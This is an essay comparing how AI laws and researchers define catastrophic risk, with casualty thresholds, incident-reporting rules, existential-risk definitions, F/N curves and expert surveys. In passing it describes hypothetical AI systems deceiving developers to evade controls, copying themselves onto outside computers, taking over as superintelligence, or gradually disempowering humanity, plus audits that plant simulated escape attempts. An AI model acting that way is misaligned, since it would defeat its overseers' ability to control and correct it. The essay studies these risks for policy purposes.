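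If the man instead released a little of the agent in each of five cities over three months, and each release killed or seriously injured 12 people, the total would be 60, more than in the theatre, and the model would have helped just as much. But unless a court treated the five releases as one incident, the harm would be below the threshold, because no single release caused more than 50 casualties. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have covered it, because it counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, legislators had cut everything after "incident", and in its list of changes the committee mentioned only that they had narrowed various definitions.

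The "single incident" clause has less effect on what the company must plan for. Someone who can make enough of the agent for five small attacks can probably make enough for one large one, so the company would have to treat its model's ability as a catastrophic risk either way. The clause matters most after an attack, when the company has to decide whether it must report what happened. It also excludes harms that build up slowly across many people, which is a bigger problem than the five-city case.

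The list of conduct is at least as restrictive as the number. If a hospital's AI system miscalculated doses and killed 60 patients, it would probably not be murder, and the law would cover it only if the model had evaded someone's control. The law also does not clearly cover a criminal who uses step-by-step advice from a model to shut down a hospital's computers, because a human directed the attack. The July version of SB 53 included models that could "assist in a cyberattack". The FRONTIER Act would restore part of this by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons. It also drops "expert-level", so any help with a weapon could count if that help is not publicly available.

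### Which incidents a company has to report

Illinois, like New York, gives companies 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table compares the main versions of the term. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

| Kind of incident | SB 53, with the July 2025 amendments | California as enacted, New York as amended | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
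|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to the weights without permission | Counts | Counts only if it leads to death or injury | Counts |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The developer loses control of the model | Counts if it causes death, injury or property damage | Counts only if it causes death or injury | Counts |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test | Counts | Counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
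| The model reaches one of the developer's danger thresholds for the first time | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |

Illinois also requires death or injury before a loss of control counts, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. All three state laws therefore treat a harmless escape differently from the federal bill. If a model copied itself onto rented computers and ran there for a week before the staff noticed, but nobody was hurt, the company would have to report it under the FRONTIER Act. Under the state laws it would not, unless the model had deceived the company and the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

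Stolen model weights raise the same problem. Under California's SB 53, a company that discovered the theft of its most dangerous model would not have to report it as a critical safety incident until someone was injured or killed, and by then the thieves might have had the model for months. Legislators added the injury condition in response to opposition from industry. SB 1047 would have required companies to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, whether or not the harm had happened.

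The federal version suits the purpose of a reporting law better, but an injury test does help screen out trivial cases. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", and an AI agent that carries on for ten seconds after a user tells it to stop has, in a sense, escaped control. Without an injury test, a cautious company might report hundreds of such malfunctions, while a less cautious one reports none. Regulators could deal with these cases by defining the term. In California, companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must at least send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, which may reveal some dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

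### Weighing a model's benefits against its risks

The state laws let each large developer decide how much catastrophic risk is too much. The FRONTIER Act has a standard, which the U.S. House of Representatives bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it when its safeguards are good enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Written as a comparison, the test is roughly:

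probability × size of the benefits > probability × size of the catastrophes that remain possible with the safeguards in place

Suppose a model has an even chance of speeding up drug research enough to save 4,000 people, an expected benefit of 2,000 lives. Without safeguards, it also has a 1 in 100 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths, so the model fails the test. If safeguards cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths fall to 100 and the model passes.

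Under this standard, the threshold of 50 casualties only determines which harms belong on the right-hand side. Those harms are then weighed by size, so an epidemic with a million deaths counts far more than a gas attack with 60, even though the low threshold includes both. Incidents with 40 casualties are left out of the calculation, however likely they are.

The standard has two weaknesses. First, it requires comparing benefits and harms in a common unit, which the bill's definition does not supply. In practice, a model's benefits will include faster software development, higher profits and better school lessons, and two honest assessors could disagree completely about how much of these would outweigh a small chance of an epidemic. Second, a very useful model could pass with poor safeguards. If the expected benefit in the example were 20,000 lives instead of 2,000, the model would pass even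 with the 1 in 100 chance of an epidemic, although the company could cut that chance a hundredfold. A better test would also require the company to have taken every precaution that was worth its cost.

Outside assessors with a federal licence would be the first to apply the standard. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would have to hire one. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to fall short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Trahan's office describes weighing benefits and risks as the benchmark for these assessments. The Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model does not depend on that weighing.

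### Why set the threshold so low?

Companies and courts can apply a number more easily than a phrase. If SB 1047 had become law, a developer whose model had contributed to 30 deaths would have needed a lawyer's opinion on whether 30 deaths count as mass casualties. With a threshold of 50, the developer only has to count the deaths. Even SB 53's critics in business, including the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, asked the committee for a "brightline threshold" for what an employee could report, because they thought the bill's whistleblower protections used subjective terms.

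The number settles only part of the question, because "foreseeable" and "materially contribute" still call for judgment. But a low number also makes it easier for a developer to estimate, before a release, whether an ability could do enough harm to meet the threshold. If the threshold were 10 million deaths, a developer whose model could help with a dangerous virus would have to predict how far an epidemic would spread, how quickly governments would respond and whether a vaccine would work. Experts would disagree by factors of a thousand. Almost any working biological or chemical weapon could harm more than 50 people, so with the lower threshold the developer can skip those predictions and work on reducing the risk.

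A low threshold also covers attacks that partly failed. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and severely injured about 50 more, while thousands went to hospital, most with milder symptoms. The sarin was impure and the cult spread it crudely. The attack could have killed far more people with better chemistry, which a capable AI model might provide.

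If a model had helped the cult, the Tokyo attack would probably have counted under today's laws, because it caused just over 60 deaths and severe injuries combined. It might not have reached the threshold of 100 in earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act unless a court also counted some of the milder cases. It would have fallen far short of a threshold of 50 deaths alone. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 and counting injuries therefore both matter for events like this, which should alarm a regulator.

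Lawmakers have often said they want to act before the worst happens. In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe. The sponsor of the Illinois law said much the same in *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, from the Illinois Senate Democrats. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. These summaries could gradually become a record of the kind that researchers on AI catastrophes lack. But the injury conditions in the state laws weaken this argument, because the most useful warnings arrive before anyone is hurt.

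A low threshold is easier to defend when the duty attached to it is light. The state laws mostly require disclosure, although Illinois also requires outside audits. If California's threshold is too low, some companies will write unnecessary reports, which is a much smaller mistake than missing an early warning. Few companies are affected even with a low threshold, because the laws apply only to frontier models and reserve most of their duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic, one of those developers, supported SB 53 and told the committee that the bill would formalize practices that it and other companies already followed.

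Disclosure does burden companies. The business groups argued that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and that a company may not know all the facts by the 15-day deadline. The second objection is fair, though California lets a company amend its report later. As for the first, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

The argument that a low threshold only creates some extra paperwork does not carry over to the FRONTIER Act, which combines a threshold of 50 with a power to stop a model. A mistaken finding under the bill could shut down a product that millions of people use. SB 1047 and New York's original act would have barred companies from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of harm, but neither set its threshold at 50.

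### Is an ordinary disaster a catastrophe?

Critics can fairly object that disasters that cause 50 casualties or cost $1 billion happen all the time, and that calling them all catastrophes leaves no separate word for a nuclear war. About 1.2 million people a year die on the world's roads, or 50 people every 22 minutes. The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. In 2024 alone, the United States had 27 weather and climate disasters that cost at least $1 billion each.

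The looser meaning could mislead people. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their "catastrophic risk" assessments with each new model. A journalist who reads that a model poses a catastrophic risk may think of human extinction, when the company means that somebody could use it to injure 60 people. Conversely, readers who have learned that the phrase usually refers to something like a bad fire may not take it seriously when a company uses it about a pandemic. The reporting deadline doesn't help them tell the difference, because it is the same for 60 casualties as for 60 million.

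Defenders of the laws can reply that a tower fire or a plane crash does not count as a catastrophe, however many people it kills, unless a frontier model helped to cause it in one of the listed ways. An attack with 51 casualties is also more worrying than a fire with 72 deaths if it shows that a model on sale to the public can guide an amateur through making a weapon. Anyone else with access to the model could repeat the attack, perhaps in a bigger crowd, whereas a fire in one building does not make a fire in the next much more likely. On this view, lawmakers chose 50 casualties as a sign that much greater harm has become possible.

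This is a good reply, but it implies that the number of casualties matters little. If the event is alarming because a model helped with a weapon, an attack that kills five people is nearly as strong a warning as one that kills 51. The state laws already apply this reasoning to a loss of control, where one injury is enough to require a report, and they could do the same for weapons.

The complaint about the word "catastrophic" is easier to answer. A legal definition applies only within its own statute, and the duties would be the same whatever lawmakers called the risk. New York's original act referred to "critical harm", and one of the Illinois bills to "critical risk". With either term, lawmakers could have kept the reporting duty at 50 casualties and reserved "catastrophe" for much larger events.

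## The case for defining catastrophe without a number

In arguments for both high and low thresholds, the number of deaths is mostly a proxy for something else, such as the failure of institutions or a model's ability to help people make weapons. Some researchers and legislators prefer to define catastrophe by the outcome they fear, whether that is the loss of humanity's future, the failure of the systems people depend on, or the loss of human control.

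### Lost potential

The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys definitions of the worst outcomes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023). The simplest is human extinction, but it needs refining. Humanity will die out eventually, so only premature extinction should count. It also need not be a disaster if humans slowly evolve into another intelligent, sentient species, or leave Earth for other planets. Greaves therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

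That still leaves out cases that worry researchers just as much. A nuclear war might leave a few survivors who farm by hand and never regain advanced technology. A dictatorship might take permanent control of the world and keep most people in misery. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the planet can feed. To include such cases, Greaves looks for a definition that covers any event about as bad as early extinction.

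One option is to judge an event by its actual results. An existential catastrophe is then an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning the value that would be lost if everyone died painlessly today. But nobody can be sure at the time whether one has happened. If a dictatorship that looked permanent falls after ten years, it was never an existential catastrophe. Trivial acts can also qualify, such as helping a stranger across the road, if they set off an unpredictable chain of events that ends in a world dictatorship a century later.

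The other option is to judge an event by what people could reasonably expect from it. This uses expected value, which works like expected deaths, with the value of each possible future in place of a number of deaths. An event is an existential catastrophe if:

expected value without the event − expected value with it > α × (expected value without the event − expected value with immediate extinction)

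Here α is a large fraction, such as 0.9. Suppose immediate extinction is worth 0, the best possible future is worth 100, and the future's expected value today is 80. A dictatorship then takes over the world. There is a 1 percent chance that people overthrow it and reach the best future, and otherwise the future is worth 5. The expected value falls to about 6, a loss of roughly 93 percent.

Most researchers in the field, including Bostrom, speak of lost "potential" instead. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, because people might still overthrow the regime. Greaves uses a similar case to reject that reading. She concludes that potential makes sense only if it accounts for how likely each future is, in which case it amounts to expected value.

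Greaves's definition doesn't use a number of deaths, but it still needs a number for α, the share of expected value an event must destroy to qualify. She suggests 90 percent but says 50 percent would also be reasonable. If the chance of overthrowing the dictatorship were 20 percent, the takeover would destroy 70 percent of the expected value and qualify only at the lower figure. Greaves accepts that the answer depends on α because she thinks the concept itself is vague in the same way. But anyone who rejects the 100-million criterion because the figure is arbitrary should object to α as well.

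### Parfit's two wars

The best-known argument for treating extinction differently from even the largest death toll comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

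With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion people and leave 83 million, roughly the population of Germany. The second would kill those 83 million as well. If only deaths count, the difference between the two wars is about a hundredth as bad as the difference between peace and the first war. The additional 83 million deaths would, on their own, fall short of the 100-million criterion.

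Parfit held the opposite view because the survivors of the first war could rebuild. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might have lived in that time. In their assessment for the U.S. government, Willis and colleagues cite an estimate of perhaps 80 trillion future people, nearly 10,000 times the number alive now.

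If Parfit is right, the largest moral difference is between nearly everyone dying and everyone dying, because extinction also prevents every later generation. Passing 100 million deaths, or a tenth of humanity, makes no comparable difference. A disaster that kills 101 million people is worse than one that kills 99 million, but only by 2 million deaths, and humanity has a future after either. A death threshold also can't distinguish between Parfit's two wars, because both are far above every threshold in use.

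The argument assumes that the survivors would recover, and that it is a loss if people who could have existed never do. The second assumption is disputed. Greaves notes that it's unclear how bad extinction would be on theories that judge outcomes by their effects on particular people. She also notes that those who care far more about preventing suffering than adding happiness may not think extinction is bad at all, though she expects even they would want a category that includes a permanent world dictatorship.

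Accepting both assumptions has an awkward result. Suppose the survivors of the first war have a 90 percent chance of rebuilding completely, and humanity's future is lost if they fail. The expected value of the future then falls from 80 to about 72, a loss of a tenth. The 8.2 billion lives cut short hardly change this result if trillions of people may live later. By Greaves's formula, the war would not be an existential catastrophe, even though it would be the deadliest event in history. That may be right about the very long term, but governments would still need a word for such a war. A definition based on lost potential therefore can't replace the idea of a global catastrophe.

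### When systems fail together

One way to define a global catastrophe without a number is to describe what stops working. In a 2021 paper on climate change, the Cambridge researcher SJ Beard and colleagues described "global systems death spirals", in which failing social and ecological systems make each other worse. For example, a run of bad harvests might lead governments to ban food exports and fight over water. Farmers elsewhere would then lose their supplies of fertilizer and fuel, and the next harvest would be even smaller. On this account, the danger comes from how failures spread, so the same drought might kill few people if trade continues and hundreds of millions if it stops.

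Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took a similar approach to disease. In 2017 they defined a global catastrophic biological risk as the risk of a sudden, extraordinary and widespread disaster "beyond the collective capability" of governments and the private sector to control. The definition is based on loss of control, so it needs no death toll.

This can matter early in an outbreak. Suppose one virus has killed 2 million people, but a vaccine is now stopping it. Another has killed 200,000, is spreading on every continent, and has no vaccine or treatment. The second is the greater danger, and officials who use the Johns Hopkins wording can say so without first predicting how many people it will kill.

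The weakness is that it's hard to tell whether a disease was impossible to control or people failed to control it. New Zealand kept COVID-19 largely out for more than a year, while many richer countries did not. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the pandemic was beyond the world's collective capability or most governments acted too late.

#### An American law without a number

The U.S. Congress also avoided a number in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the law behind RAND's assessment. The act refers generally to setbacks to civilization, and it also defines a "catastrophic incident", which can involve extraordinary casualties, mass evacuations, or severe disruption to the economy, government or national morale, so a disaster could qualify without killing many people. Its definition of "existential risk" in the official text on GovInfo covers only extinction,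 so a permanent world dictatorship would count as a global catastrophe but not as an existential one.

In applying the act, Willis and colleagues considered people's well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths. They also found that chronic disease raises much the same problem for the threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage as tobacco does for the 100-million criterion. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, and heart disease and strokes kill more than 20 million, so people who use the threshold must have a new and sudden event in mind. But requiring the event to be new and sudden would also exclude slow harms, such as the gradual damage from climate change. And because the threshold covers only deaths and money, a government could break down without meeting it.

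Willis and colleagues included slow harms in their assessment, such as AI that gradually becomes part of critical infrastructure until civilization collapses. That example doesn't fit their own definition of collapse well, because they define it as a "relatively rapid" process. They also kept the 10-million threshold as one measure among several, which suggests that a number is still useful to people who have to compare volcanoes with nuclear wars, even if it can't be the whole definition.

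### Losing control with few deaths

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a very powerful AI, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until an ordinary shock brings it down. For example, fake videos might make voters distrust every election result, while automated cyberattacks wear down banks and hospitals and mass surveillance destroys trust in the government. A power failure that a healthy country would have repaired in a week could then set off a permanent collapse.

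None of the earlier harms has to cause 50 casualties in a single incident, so a regulator who waited for that number might see no reason to act until the collapse had begun. This is a good argument against using death thresholds as a warning system, but a weaker one against using them to define a catastrophe, because the final collapse would probably kill enormous numbers of people. Kasirzadeh's two types of risk develop differently but can have the same outcome. She also doesn't say how much accumulated damage is too much.

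The strongest argument for a definition without a number is that an outcome could be catastrophic while causing few deaths at any stage. Suppose governments and companies hand decisions to AI systems one by one, because the systems decide faster and usually better. After forty years, AI manages the power grid, the courts, the armed forces and most of the economy. People still vote, but the politicians they elect can't change what the systems do. Nobody remembers how to do the work without them, and switching them off would stop the supply of food. No one has died as a result, and everyone is healthy and fairly rich, but humanity has permanently lost the power to decide its own future.

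*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts three endpoints as existential catastrophe: extinction; irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild enough of civilization; and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over the future and every realistic means of getting it back. The endpoints can overlap and need not happen in any order. Deaths alone can't measure how bad these outcomes are, because a large and healthy population might be permanently powerless, while the survivors of a disaster that killed many people might recover.

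They divide the total risk into two parts, which in simplified form are:

chance of an existential outcome = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it ends in a permanent loss) + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe

Suppose "catastrophe" means an event that kills at least 100 million people. If AI has a 10 percent chance of causing one, and 5 percent of such catastrophes end in a permanent loss, the chance of a permanent loss from catastrophe is 0.5 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance of a permanent loss through gradual disempowerment, without mass deaths, the total is 2.5 percent. Counting only events above the threshold would miss four-fifths of that risk.

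These figures are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any probabilities, so their formula shows only that a threshold could miss most of the risk. They also require anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment to explain why people could never recover their influence. Heavy dependence on AI is not enough, because people delegate decisions all the time and usually keep ways to take them back.

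The 100-million criterion could still cover disempowerment as an equivalent harm if people could agree on how many deaths would be as bad as losing self-government.

#### Is losing control a catastrophe in itself?

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, study how an AI far more intelligent than humans could seize control and use it to cause a catastrophe. They deliberately leave "major global catastrophe" undefined because it depends on hard moral questions, such as how much distant generations matter and whether the AI itself matters morally. They could map the events that could lead to such a catastrophe without settling these questions.

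They make one exception, assuming for the purposes of the model that an AI able to dominate humanity is not a catastrophe merely because it exists. They call this position contestable and don't endorse it, but chose it as a reasonable starting point that much of the debate already took for granted.

The assumption changes their model a great deal. Barrett and Baum list six conditions, all required for a catastrophe. Three give an AI the power to dominate the world: superintelligence is possible through repeated self-improvement, people build an AI that can improve itself in this way, and they fail to contain it. The other three make its actions dangerous: people fail to give it safe goals, it doesn't develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from causing harm. If losing control were itself a catastrophe, the first three conditions would be enough, and giving the AI safe goals would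 no longer prevent one.

People who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether rule by an AI would be a catastrophe. Someone who values self-government for its own sake will see a disaster even if the AI rules kindly, while someone who cares only about how well people live may not. A death threshold hides this disagreement, because the death rate can be the same under a kind AI as in a free society. A definition based on control makes the disagreement visible, but legislators who adopted one would still have to decide how much control people need to keep.

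### Can anyone audit or forecast it?

The main objection to these definitions is that nobody can tell when an event meets them. Investigators can count the dead after a gas attack but not the lost potential, and a company's auditor has no way to measure human control. Permanence is even harder to establish, because a society that hasn't recovered after fifty years might still recover in the next fifty.

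In one of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship uses AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else still reasonably hopes for a successful revolt. If forecasters had bet on whether humanity would permanently lose control by then, nobody outside the inner circle could settle the bet. Extinction is much clearer, yet Willis and colleagues point out that the 2022 forecasting tournament defined even that with a number, counting humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

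The 2022 act shows how hard it is to forecast without a number. It requires an assessment with separate expert estimates of how likely catastrophic events are and how bad they would be, according to GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. Willis and colleagues could say that the largest volcanic eruptions happen about once in 15,000 years, but for AI they called the likelihood "deeply uncertain" and found little evidence or rigorous modelling to go on.

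However, the lack of a number is probably not the main reason the estimates differ. Estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80 percent, even though "nuclear war" is a fairly clear event. Nobody has the evidence needed to settle the question, and a more precise definition would not provide it.

A better reply to the objection is that people can measure the steps that lead to a catastrophe, even if they can't measure the catastrophe itself. Sienicki and Sienicki propose estimating how often people detect dangerous AI behavior in time, how often they stop it once they detect it, and how often essential services survive or recover after a disruption. Each estimate needs a particular system, a set of tasks, an observation period and a definition of success.

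An auditor might plant 100 simulated attempts by an AI agent to copy itself to outside computers. If the staff notice 90 in time and stop 72, 28 would have succeeded. The auditor should also record false alarms, since staff who shut everything down twice a day would catch every attempt but make the system useless. To test for gradual disempowerment, a power company could run its grid without AI for one day a year. If its engineers did this easily in 2027 but failed in 2032, the public would have a measurable sign that people were losing control, even though nobody had died.

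Greaves writes that a definition based on value can be hard to apply, so researchers can replace it with a factual description of the cases they think matter most. The description will be narrower, and people with different beliefs may think it leaves out what matters. For example, a power company might pass its yearly test while elected officials lost all influence over the army.

Such proxies also need numerical thresholds. Somebody has to decide whether 28 escapes in 100 are too many, and that choice may be no less arbitrary than a threshold of 50 casualties. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that results from today's systems may not hold for more capable ones, and that recovery from local incidents doesn't show how well people would recover from a global one.

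But supporters of death thresholds also need proxies before a disaster, which is why companies rely on capability thresholds. Counting deaths is more useful afterwards, when a court or regulator has to decide whether an event counts as a catastrophe. Legislators could keep casualty counts for that purpose and also require companies to report a loss of control even when nobody is hurt, as the FRONTIER Act would.

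## The case for no line: expected deaths and graded scales

A definition based on lost potential or human control still needs a cut-off, such as the 90 percent that Greaves suggests for lost value. Some people take the more radical position that no cut-off is necessary. They agree that some disasters are far worse than others, but they would compare risks on a scale instead of sorting them into catastrophes and everything else.

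### One death short of a catastrophe

Suppose a pandemic has killed 99,999,999 people, then one more patient dies. Under the 100-million criterion, that death makes the pandemic a catastrophe. Yet it is no worse than the death before it, and hospitals, governments and food supplies are in the same state as a minute earlier. The same goes for the 51st casualty under California's law. Critics call such thresholds arbitrary because they separate two nearly identical events, and nobody can name a difference between them that would justify it.

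A threshold can also put risks in the wrong order:

| | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths | Meets the 100-million criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1 in 100 | 99 million | 990,000 | No |
| Risk B | 1 in 1,000 | 101 million | 101,000 | Yes |

Risk A has nearly ten times as many expected deaths as risk B and would kill only 2 percent fewer people if it happened. A foundation that funded only work on risks above the threshold would fund work on B and ignore A. It would also stop funding work on a pandemic if a new vaccine cut the worst case from 110 million deaths to 90 million.

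### Adding up expected deaths

The simplest alternative is to rank risks by their expected deaths. An analyst can then also work out how many of these deaths each safety measure would prevent. For example, cutting the chance of risk A from 10 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000 would prevent 99,000 expected deaths, almost as many as eliminating risk B.

This is ordinary practice in risk management. The international standard ISO 31000 advises organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company divide its safety budget consistently between the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the company could do this from the estimates alone,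 without setting a threshold.

Measuring risks by expected deaths treats risk A the same as the certain loss of 990,000 lives, although only risk A could overwhelm every country's ability to help. Anyone who thinks deaths are worse when they happen all at once needs a method that measures probability and the number of deaths separately.

### Curves that show how often and how many

Engineers who assess nuclear and chemical plants have such a method, the F/N curve. N is a number of deaths, and F is the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. To draw the curve, an engineer lists every accident she can think of, with its frequency and death toll. For each N, she then adds up the frequencies of the accidents that would kill at least N people.

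Suppose a chemical plant could have three kinds of accident: a leak that kills 10 people once in 2,000 years, an explosion that kills 100 once in 4,000 years, and a toxic cloud that kills 1,000 once in a million years.

| Deaths (N) | Accidents that kill at least N people | Frequency per year (F) | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Leak, explosion, toxic cloud | 0.000751 | 1,300 years |
| 100 | Explosion, toxic cloud | 0.000251 | 4,000 years |
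| 1,000 | Toxic cloud | 0.000001 | 1 million years |

The plant's expected deaths are 0.031 a year, or about one death every 32 years. The curve also shows that disasters with 100 deaths are a realistic danger, while disasters with 1,000 are very unlikely.

A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) extended its approach to tolerable risk from nuclear power to other industries. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. The plant above exceeds this limit because its explosion and toxic cloud have a combined frequency of about once in 4,000 years. When HSE compared some 1,400 British sites with the limit, about 50 exceeded it. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses almost the same number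 of casualties but sets no frequency.

Analysts often extend the British criterion to accidents of other sizes, so that an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times as rare:

highest tolerable frequency per year = 0.01 ÷ number of deaths

With 50 deaths, this gives 1 in 5,000. Some countries use a steeper line, on which an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times as rare. A steeper line expresses the view that large disasters are worse than their death tolls alone suggest. On either line, nothing special happens at 100 million deaths. On the British one, the tolerable frequency for 99 million deaths is only 2 percent higher than for 101 million. (Both are around once in 10 billion years, which nobody could ever demonstrate. HSE meant its criterion for industrial sites, not for threats to humanity.)

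The curve removes the sudden jump, but somebody still has to decide how high to draw the limit. Koessler and colleagues report that, for accidents with 1,000 deaths, British authorities consider a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities consider 1 in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. Part of the difference may be due to scope, since a limit for a whole activity can reasonably be looser than one for a single site. But a factor of 100,000 suggests that choosing a tolerable probability can be at least as arbitrary as choosing a death toll.

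Regulators soften this problem in two ways. First, they set two limits with a wide band between them. In the British nuclear industry, a risk to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, a company must usually keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Second, they attach mild consequences to the limit. According to *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major hazard sites, HSE's policy is not to force companies to reduce risks that are a concern only because many people could die at once. HSE expects them to take low-cost measures voluntarily and to make larger changes when equipment wears out.

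### A survey with five classes of harm

AI has no accident statistics that could produce a reliable F/N curve, so researchers have asked experts to judge how likely harms of different sizes are. Saeri and colleagues, working with the research group MIT FutureTech, ran the largest such study. They surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own answers. This procedure, called the Delphi method, is meant to clear up misunderstandings without hiding real disagreements.

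The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five classes of harm according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech defined the classes for ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and to democracy. Here are two of the ten.

| Class | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
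|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

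Assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. AI systems with dangerous capabilities came highest, at 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent and the centralization of power at 18 percent. When the experts assumed instead that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions, the first two figures fell to 12 percent, but all 24 risks stayed at 5 percent or more.

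There are reasons to read these startling numbers cautiously. A loss of $100 billion is enough to put a risk in the top class even if nobody dies, so the 12.8 percent for false information is not a forecast of a million deaths. The experts were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than most and less accurate than practised forecasters. They also cite forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths and produced estimates for 2030 of 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The much higher threshold explains part of the gap, but nobody can tell how much.

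Classes give more information than a single threshold. A reader who thinks 1 million deaths is too high a threshold can combine the top two classes, which lowers the death threshold to about 100. *Unmitigated?* (2026) does this when it compares the experts' judgments with the risks that large companies acknowledge. But readers can't raise the threshold, because the top class includes both an epidemic with 1.1 million deaths and human extinction. The survey therefore can't show how likely the experts thought 100 million deaths were.

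A scale with five classes still has four borders, and the critics' objection to the 100-million criterion applies to each of them. During a trial run, Saeri and colleagues raised the border for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They warn that such small changes could push some risks above or below 10 percent.

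Averaging across classes creates a further problem. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers both have a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5 percent for the first and 16.6 percent for the second. An average treats every step on the scale as equal, so a certain class 4 event scores the same as an even chance of class 3 or class 5. A certain loss of 200 people could therefore score the same as an even chance of losing more than a million. Ranking risks by expected deaths would avoid this mistake.

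### Pairing a severity with a tolerable probability

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that regulators and AI companies should use risk thresholds, as the nuclear and chemical industries do. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, a threshold might limit how much a new model may raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

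A regulator could set several such pairs at once. To use invented figures, it might allow a new model to raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people by up to 1 in 100,000, and the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1 million by up to 1 in 100 million. Together, the pairs would form a rough F/N limit, and a death toll of 100 million would need no special treatment.

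How a limit is defined matters as much as its number. If a company has a separate limit for each kind of attack, the total risk can be several times higher than any one limit, so narrow categories need stricter limits. American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. The government later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. Companies also need to know what to compare a model with. If each could count the dangerous models it expects from competitors as part of the background risk, every company might behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

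Koessler and colleagues did not propose specific risk thresholds for AI. They thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for a threshold alone to decide whether a company may release a model, and noted that a fixed threshold gives companies a motive to produce low estimates. In their view, thresholds should for now be one consideration among several, used mainly to help choose which model abilities call for extra safeguards.

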